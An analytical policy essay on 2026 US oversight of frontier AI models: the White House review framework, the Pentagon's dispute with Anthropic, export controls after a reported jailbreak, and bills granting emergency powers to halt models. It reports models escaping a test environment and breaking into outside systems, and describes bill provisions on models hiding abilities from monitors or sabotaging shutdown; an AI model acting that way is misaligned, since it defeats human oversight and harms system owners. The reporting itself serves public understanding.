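The agencies had until 1 August to turn section 3 into a working framework. Three days before the deadline, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed the questions still open: how the review would work, whether it was truly voluntary, and what counted as a frontier model. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that an official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would begin to use it.

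Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from a meeting at the White House on 4 August. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes officials going through the framework with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Some of those present were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details, so calling the framework "final" overstates how settled it was. The national cyber director and the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce shared the work, with no single official in charge.

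The administration also told the companies that it would leave open-weight models out of the review for now. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the same exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

In September more than 25 organizations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the document. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) explains their complaint that the White House had shown it to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers, so the biggest laboratories knew rules that their competitors didn't. The document was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without the text, outsiders can hardly check how many models have gone through the review, how long officials kept them, or what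 happened to any company that declined.

The attorneys general had warned of this secrecy in their 2024 letter, saying that closed-door review would help large incumbents. Such review did arrive, but under a president most of them supported and without the Defense Production Act, so the verdict on their prediction of closed-door review is "right endpoint by another path". The claim that the secrecy has entrenched the large companies is still only an allegation.

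### Whether a voluntary review can work as a license

Critics gave several reasons to expect de facto licensing from the June order.

Companies may be unable to refuse to take part in the voluntary program. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said the White House was running a system of "soft compliance". She argued that the program is voluntary in name, but that a company cannot refuse once the White House decides its model threatens national security. Government customers add commercial pressure, and TechTarget warned that businesses with federal contracts might face an unofficial requirement to take part.

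Another reason is that institutions tend to outlast their original purpose. *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a client note from the law firm Ropes & Gray, called the order "voluntary in form" but pointed to the NSA benchmarks and government-managed review window it sets up. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), from the law firm Skadden, said the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. Thierer went further, telling Lennett that open-ended orders like this one give officials more ways to control AI, possibly including models' output, and referring to the "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'".

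Others reply that none of this is very new. The Congressional Research Service reads the order as broadly continuing a federal approach built on voluntary tests and partnerships with companies, and cites the NIST agreements as an earlier case of government access before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had accepted such access, and nobody called it a license. Washington Technology similarly concluded that the administration wanted to see advanced models early without creating a formal approval process.

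This reply is right about early access but omits some differences. NIST writes standards and has no power to punish a software company, whereas the new arrangement puts an intelligence agency in charge of a secret threshold and gives officials a say in who else may use the model. A company risked little by refusing NIST, but if it refuses the NSA, it has to consider what other parts of the government might do.

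The best evidence for the critics is OpenAI's GPT-5.6. 高 reports that at the end of June, OpenAI limited the model's first release to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved access case by case. For a short period, customers needed an official's consent to use a leading AI company's newest model, though no statute required it.

The prediction was therefore partly right, though there is some doubt about how the restriction came about. The framework did not exist yet, so the review process cannot have produced it. The administration had taken action against Anthropic only about two weeks earlier, and any company would have understood the risk of refusing. The export-control power probably had more influence. Still, the order's fifth step is choosing trusted partners together with the government, so the restriction may have taken its form from the order.

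The exemption for open-weight models is evidence against a broader reading. Developers can apparently avoid review by publishing their model's weights, which a real licensing system would not allow. A clearer test would come if a company declined the review and released a powerful closed model anyway. Ji would be right if officials then found a reason to punish the company, but if they did nothing, the framework could fairly be called voluntary.

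### Whether the second order descends from the first

The 2023 order and its June 2026 successor differ more than they overlap. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of their tasks are similar, and both asked the government to learn about models' ability to find and exploit software flaws. Someone who had warned in 2023 that reporting would lead to government review of models before release could cite the June 2026 order as proof.

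| | Order 14110, section 4.2 (2023) | Order 14409, section 3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| Statute cited | Defense Production Act | None in particular |
| Lead agencies | Commerce | Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency |
| Models covered | Above a public compute threshold | Above a classified threshold for cyber ability |
| What the government gets | Reports and test results | Access to the model |
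| Dangers in view | Biological, cyber and others | Cyber |

The 2026 order is weaker in the first row but goes further in the fifth, because a company that volunteers gives the government use of its model and not only a description of it. The 2026 order kept none of the 2023 order's legal mechanisms, and the administration did not want to present it as a continuation. Its opening section attacks the constraints that "the prior administration" had placed on developers, and the White House contrasted its work "hand-in-hand" with industry with Biden's top-down approach, according to JURIST.

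A common cause explains the resemblance better. Models became much better at cyberattacks, and 高 dates the White House's change of attitude to when those risks became obvious in 2026. An administration facing such models would probably have wanted to examine them before release even if Biden had never signed the 2023 order.

If anything carried over to the 2026 review, it was the habit of voluntary testing that began with the NIST agreements. Those agreements date from the Biden years, but they did not depend on the reporting duty in section 4.2 and would have stayed in place if a court had struck down that duty in 2024. The duty therefore seems to have done little to bring about the 2026 review, and the critics who fought section 4.2 as the route to government vetting were mostly fighting the wrong provision.

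## Government control of AI companies through older powers

The strongest prediction of state control came from Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In a podcast interview with the journalist Bari Weiss in December 2024, he described meetings that year with Biden administration officials. By his account, they told him not to fund AI startups because the industry would consist of two or three large companies, which the government would control and protect from competition. He objected that universities everywhere already taught the mathematics behind AI. He said the officials replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do so again.

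Sam Altman disputed this account. Both men had interests at stake, since Andreessen's firm invests in startups and OpenAI would have been an obvious member of any protected group. Altman also couldn't know everything officials had told other people. No recording or minutes of the meetings have become public.

The administration's public actions give little support to the claim that it planned to allow only two or three AI companies. It required developers to report to the government but did not stop anyone from building a model, and its January 2025 export rule did not limit how many companies could build one. In July 2024 a Commerce Department agency advised against restricting open-weight models for the time being, which would be odd advice under such a plan. An official may still have described the plan to Andreessen in private without it ever becoming policy.

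Biden left office in January 2025, so the prediction about his officials is untested. The broader fear, that the federal government would start giving AI companies orders, is easier to check because the Trump administration tried twice in the first half of 2026.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The first attempt grew out of a Pentagon contract with Anthropic, awarded in July 2025 and worth up to $200 million. American intelligence and defense agencies had used the company's model Claude since 2024. In fall 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

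On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and stop the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies from working with it. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The court later observed that Hegseth had threatened to treat the same company as both a danger and essential to national security.

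Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Hegseth did not carry out the threat to use the Defense Production Act.

That threat bears on Chilson's warning that Biden's order would set a precedent for regulating AI under the act. Hegseth threatened to use the act's power to compel supply, whereas the order had relied on its power to collect information. Presidents had used the act to direct production for decades, so Hegseth had little need for Biden's order as a precedent. Huddleston, who had predicted in 2024 that developers would end up asking permission, also objected to Hegseth's threats. In a post that the Cato Institute publicized, she argued that blacklisting Anthropic would show other companies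 what the government was willing to do to force changes in their products.

The Pentagon based the supply-chain label on two procurement laws, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and a law from 2010, when Congress worried that a global technology industry had left military systems open to attack. The 2010 law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. In its 2012 instructions, the Pentagon described the threat as coming from foreign intelligence, terrorists or "other hostile elements".

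Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, with different results. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend one of them while it considered the case. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the court weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict".

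On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The judge found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. The judge also found that the facts did not support the designation under the 2010 law. Officials had argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the company could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The morning after Hegseth signed the designation, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying it emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a new contract and said "we are very close here".

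The appeals court upheld the other designation two to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that there was a risk covered by the 2018 law. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

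Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. The San Francisco judge rejected the much broader attempt to cut Anthropic off from every company that does business with the military. The restrictions that survived are the ones that least resemble state control, because declining to buy a product is an ordinary decision for a customer.

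### Eighteen days in June

The second conflict was over products that Anthropic was already selling. On Tuesday, 9 June 2026, it released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and their report reached the government. The rest happened quickly:

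- **12 June:** At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It could no longer give any foreign national access to either model without a license, and News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened civil and criminal penalties. The ban covered the company's own foreign employees. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* puts the time to comply at under ninety minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.
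- **14 June:** A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", as Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported.
- **15 June:** Talks between the two sides ended without a deal, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*.
- **18 June:** Four members of the House, from both parties, sent Lutnick twelve questions about his legal authority and evidence. Their letter, published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked whether other models had the same abilities.
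- **23 June:** Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its platform on Fable, sued the government.
- **26 June:** The Commerce Department let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown had met Lutnick, while Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction.
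- **30 June:** Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned to the public the next day.

The release came with conditions. According to DW, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

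In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff to help with their tests, and a share of its computing power. It was still coordinating with them on which additional partners could have Mythos. Trump's order had made early access voluntary four weeks earlier, but Anthropic was now offering it under the threat of another shutdown, which comes close to de facto licensing for one company.

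In the same month, the government asked OpenAI to accept limits on GPT-5.6, whereas Anthropic had received an order with penalties attached. *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026) described mounting criticism of White House pressure on both companies.

### The dispute over the danger

The government gave its reasons mostly outside the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the account of David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both the administration and Anthropic had demonstrated a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety.

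Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the same technique as trivial, saying that it essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic later found that every other model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working demonstration of an attack in Amazon's report. It still retrained a filter, which then blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests.

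The company argued that the government's standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if officials applied it to the whole industry. It still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in a statute.

Anthropic ran these tests itself, and at first officials had given it only verbal evidence, so Sacks may have had something worse in mind. But if older models could do the same work and stayed on sale, the danger in the report does not explain why only Anthropic's models came under export controls. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models, and that Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. A grudge is a plausible explanation, though the pressure on OpenAI later in June suggests it was not the whole one.

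Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. Members asked about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler answered, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the department based the decision on its evaluation of the risks of the model's spread.

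### How a letter can require a license

Lutnick's order relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian technology with military uses. Exporters normally check a public list to see whether a product needs a license. The list had no entry that fit Fable, because the Trump administration had rescinded the Biden rule that would have added model weights.

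The department can also act without the list by privately informing a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a license for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that officials had used such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Using one to bar all foreign nationals from a model was unprecedented. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

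It is doubtful that the law reaches that far. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China. His order applied to foreigners of every nationality, and he did not say which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. He also cited a section of the 2018 act on emerging technologies, and the four House members asked whether his department had followed its consultation and public-notice steps.

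More fundamentally, it is unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Someone who uses Fable sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. In 2016 the export-control bureau said that potential access to technology is not in itself a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

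The department could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. Harvard Law Review argues that this possibility does not make the answers an export of the model itself. It compares the answers to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The rules exclude object code from deemed exports, even though an engineer can, with effort, work back from it to the source code.

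Rozenshtein is somewhat more sympathetic to the government. He calls the legal framework "facially plausible" and suggests that some of the models' answers might be controlled technology if they contain the information needed to build or use a controlled cyber tool. The Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not single out any answers. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, so its members evidently doubted that existing law already covered it.

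A company that receives such a letter can apply for a license or negotiate, but it has few ways to contest the letter. Kessler told the committee that an "is informed" letter does not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review license applications, and that this one had no interagency review. The 2018 act also exempts export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law under which courts review agency actions. A challenger would therefore have to argue that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. The San Francisco judge who ruled against the Pentagon over its label relied partly on the Administrative Procedure Act, which Anthropic could not have used against the export order.

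No court ruled on the June order, so the department can try the same legal theory again. Legion sued, arguing that the government had exceeded the 2018 act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026), but dropped the suit once access came back (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026).

### Where the powers came from

| Power | Law | Use against Anthropic | Outcome |
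|---|---|---|---|
| Compelling a company to supply the government | Defense Production Act, 1950 | Threat only | Not used |
| Excluding a supplier from national security systems | Military procurement law, 2010 | First supply-chain label | A judge found it unlawful in August 2026 |
| Excluding a supplier because of supply-chain risk | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 2018 | Second supply-chain label | An appeals court upheld it in September 2026 |
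| Requiring a license for foreign access | Export Control Reform Act, 2018 | Order of 12 June | Lifted on 30 June, but the department may reimpose it |

Congress passed all four laws before ChatGPT existed, and none of them is an AI safety law. The safety measures of 2023 and 2024 therefore provided none of the legal authority used in either conflict.

Someone who had warned of a slippery slope could argue that years of talk about catastrophic AI, and the testing bodies set up in response, made officials more willing to use older powers on new models. This is Volokh's mechanism of changing attitudes, and some evidence supports it. Kessler attributed the government's assessment of frontier models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body that began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute. Anthropic had warned repeatedly about distillation, which gives the department its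 best argument that access is an export. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protections against arbitrary decisions.

But the testing body seems to have played a small part in the decision. The warning came from Amazon, and Lutnick's letter gave no test results. Anthropic says the center's researchers have since examined both the original and the new safeguards and consider them extraordinarily strong. If so, their work is more likely to have helped end the ban than to have justified it. Alarm about cyberattacks, which also explains the June order, is a more likely cause of the ban than safety campaigning. In the Pentagon dispute, the government attacked a company for keeping safety limits, so safety advocacy is very unlikely to have been the motive.

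Some critics argue that the lack of safety rules was the problem. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that officials use blunt tools because the United States has no trusted, standard process for evaluating models and no proportionate remedies when it finds a flaw. Just Security similarly concludes that, without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may be able to act only through private letters to individual companies. On this view, a law with clear tests and a right of appeal would have made the June shutdown less likely, which is the opposite of what a slippery-slope argument would predict.

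That argument is persuasive about the lack of proportionate remedies but less so about the lack of a process, because Trump had ordered one ten days earlier. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticizes the administration for bypassing its own voluntary framework and choosing the fastest and least accountable power it had. The framework was not yet ready, but officials could have tested Fable under the existing agreements while it stayed on sale.

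Kessler's testimony suggests that the older powers will still put pressure on companies now that the framework exists. A congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the spread of a model whose developer ignored the order, and that companies now knew it. His answer supports Ji's claim that companies cannot really refuse the voluntary review, though the pressure Kessler described comes from the 2018 act.

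Andreessen's broader prediction was partly right. The government kept a company's leading product off the market for eighteen days and allowed it back only after extracting promises about future models. But it did not limit the industry to two or three companies, forbid new ones, or include open-weight models in its review. The officials who gave the orders served the president Andreessen had endorsed in 2024, and they used laws that already existed when Andreessen met Biden's staff.

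## The 2026 bills that would let Washington block a model

Lutnick had to stretch an export law to take Anthropic's models off the market. Soon after, members of both parties began proposing bills that would let the federal government stop a frontier model explicitly on safety grounds. These bills come closest to what opponents of the early reporting duties feared, but none had become law by early December 2026.

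### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the most detailed proposal in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power would apply to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, regardless of the company's revenue.

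A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to contribute by helping someone make or release a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or by evading human control. The bill defines an "imminent" risk as a "present or impending" one. A risk can be present while the harm is still years away, so the Secretary would have a lot of discretion.

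An emergency order would work like this:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the company receives it. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing that there is no time.
2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show "adequate evidence" for the order, but can also choose the hearing officer.
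3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must replace it with a final order, which needs a written finding and the facts behind it.
4. The final order lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, with a fresh finding each time.
5. Once there is a final order, the company can sue in the federal district court in Washington and then appeal. The court can set the order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but the order stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it.

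Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill's weak point is that while a provisional order was in force, a company could argue in court that the statute itself is unconstitutional but could not challenge the evidence. The government lifted its restrictions on Anthropic after eighteen days, so a similar shutdown under this bill could begin and end before any court looked at the reasons for it. The bill would still have helped Anthropic by requiring Lutnick to describe the danger, state what would end the order and notify Congress within three days. If Anthropic had asked for a hearing, he would also have had to show the company the information he relied on.

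The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This clause seems to be a response to the June shutdown, but it covers only restrictions imposed because of such a risk, and Lutnick's letter cited military intelligence. A later Secretary could do the same and argue that the clause did not apply.

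The FRONTIER Act belongs on the fifth step of government power, one short of licensing. It does contain a licensing system, but for auditors. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the largest developers would have to retain an independent verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department. If that organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours. The summary lists no requirement that developers get anyone's consent before releasing a model.

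The July text gave little detail about who would run all this. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the definitions created the post of Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules and license the auditors. Trahan's revisions of November 2026 would set up a new office in the Commerce Department and add corrective orders, which could supply some of the proportionate remedies that Rasser found missing in June.

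### Other proposals for the same power

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, released the AI Kill Switch Act the same week the FRONTIER Act came out. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in an emergency, with fines of up to $20 million a day for refusing. The homeland security secretary would first consult the director of national intelligence and the commerce secretary.

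Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that the bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model trained with more than $100 million worth of computing. These companies would have to be able to stop the model and cut off its users. They would also have to report certain incidents within 15 days, including a model hiding an ability from its monitors, sabotaging a lawful shutdown, or causing ten or more deaths through unintended conduct. The bill ties intervention to events like a model's attempt at concealment, which are easier to check than a forecast of catastrophe.

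In the Senate, majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill of their own. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays Reuters' account of the terms as of September. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court.

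The senators had published no text and were still arguing over how much power the government would have and who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. If the draft let a company release a model only after it passed such a test, it would create a licensing system. If officials could only intervene after a bad result, the draft would go only as far as the FRONTIER Act. An outline for another bill, the SAFE AI Act, also includes an emergency power to stop dangerous models.

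At the end of November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It lists five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier AI development. The government could block training it considered too risky. The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to itself.

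Amodei still opposes stopping or pausing AI development, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". His plan also fits the fifth step if the waiting period ends without an official's approval. But it goes further than the Senate draft by letting officials act during training, before there is a finished model to release.

Not all AI companies asked for the government to have this power. In June, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law that would have made testing mandatory without letting the government block a model. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examined the blueprint provision by provision.

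### Whether reporting laws or new dangers produced the bills

Opponents of reporting duties could say that these bills prove them right, arguing that the earlier laws gave Congress ready-made definitions, agencies and habits, and that a power to block models was the natural next step. The rival explanation is that Congress reacted to the shock of 2026, when AI models became much better at cyberattacks and some of them broke into outside systems.

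The wording of the federal bills supports the slippery-slope prediction. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion and nearly the same list of dangers. Trahan's summary names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as "closely related" statutes when explaining which state laws the bill would displace. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, the Great American AI Act, gave companies 15 days to report an incident, the same as SB 53. The July bill cut this to 72 hours, as *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, which matches the deadline in the RAISE Act.

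California's definition of catastrophic risk helps decide what a company must write about in its safety plan. The FRONTIER Act borrows that definition almost unchanged and would use it beyond the reporting rules, to help decide whether a company may run its model at all.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has also carried over from the Biden years. In June the House science committee advanced Obernolte's bill to make it permanent by putting it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

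Perhaps the best evidence for the slippery slope comes from a supporter of the earlier laws. Amodei wrote in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that transparency laws had been meant to prepare the way for a fast reaction later. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that the company had supported the state laws but that transparency alone was "no longer sufficient". Opponents who suspected that some backers of SB 53 would eventually want more were right about Anthropic. Volokh's point that it can be rational to resist a small measure when its backers want a larger one applies here.

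But the idea of blocking dangerous models is older than SB 53. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) summarizes a Senate bill from December 2024 that would have created a federal office to review AI models and banned the deployment of risky ones. The bill came nine months before Newsom signed SB 53 but after Biden's reporting order. That order could still have led to it, though senators had been proposing licenses since 2023.

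A bill can also supply wording for later bills without becoming law. Like SB 1047, the Kill Switch Act measures its $100 million threshold at the market price of cloud computing and requires companies to be able to shut their models down. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but that did not stop members of Congress from reusing its ideas. This weakens the slippery-slope case for voting down the first measure, because later lawmakers may still use its definitions. The Kill Switch Act also gives its power to Homeland Security, whereas Biden's order had companies report to Commerce.

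Officials' alarm at a new model explains the timing much better than the state reporting laws do. In May 2026, Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described officials reconsidering a government review of new models, an idea they had recently mocked. It attributed the change to Mythos, an Anthropic model that was good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to worry them. The columnist disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Still, his explanation fits what the White House did, because the state laws had not made officials any keener on safety rules during the previous year.

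In July OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented" cyber incident involving two of its most advanced models, Politico reported in *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). A model had broken out of OpenAI's test environment and reached outside systems. The incident involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Over the next two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed break-ins by their own models.

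Lawmakers cited the OpenAI incident directly:

- In Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, Lieu argued that it showed the need for mandatory safeguards as AI moves from answering questions to taking actions.
- A supporter whom Rep. Lori Trahan quoted in her announcement of the FRONTIER Act said that a model had escaped "just this week" and that such incidents should not stay behind closed doors.
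- Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act because of the incident, as Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August.

The incident probably didn't give Obernolte and Trahan the idea of an emergency power, however. Their bill is dated 22 July, only days after OpenAI's disclosure, and their staff are unlikely to have written the emergency section in that time. It takes up about sixteen pages, with two types of order, deadlines, hearings and rules for the courts. Mythos and the June shutdown are more plausible reasons for including the power, and the clause making the procedure exclusive points to the shutdown in particular.

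The state laws may have helped the federal bills by giving companies that dislike differing state rules a reason to want a single federal law. Supporters of a federal law can ask for stronger powers in return. Representative Scott Peters, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, praised its uniform standards as an alternative to fifty sets of state rules, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. This would be a kind of slippery slope, but one that depends on companies wanting uniform rules and has little to do with definitions.

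I think the bills were mainly a response to Mythos and the July incident. Without SB 53, lawmakers would probably still have proposed a power to stop models, but they would have needed longer to write it. The reporting laws therefore likely had a small slippery-slope effect. Congress has enacted none of the bills, so the verdict on the prediction that reporting laws would lead to a blocking power is "not borne out by December 2026", though a single vote in 2027 could change that.

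### Capture and other objections

David Sacks's main charge is regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Well before these bills, he accused people who warn about AI of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", as Platformer recalled. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), he also called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture.

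Sacks's most specific complaint concerned a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces his October post, in which he objected that the draft covered models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual threshold. He predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups. As computing gets cheaper, more companies cross any fixed threshold, so this slippery-slope prediction could come true without a dishonest official or a later vote.

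Some supporters of regulation also worry about capture. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reported that Amodei's proposals got a chilly reception outside his company.

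Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act reply that its duties grow with a company's size:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained or started to train a model above 10^26 operations | Report on each new model, report critical incidents, obey emergency orders |
| Large frontier | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit |
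| Very large frontier | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Have a licensed organization assess whether its safety measures are adequate |

The most expensive duties would therefore fall on companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, while a startup that used somebody else's model would have none of them. Officials could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, which addresses much of Sacks's criticism of the 10^25 draft. He had conceded that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to "true frontier companies".

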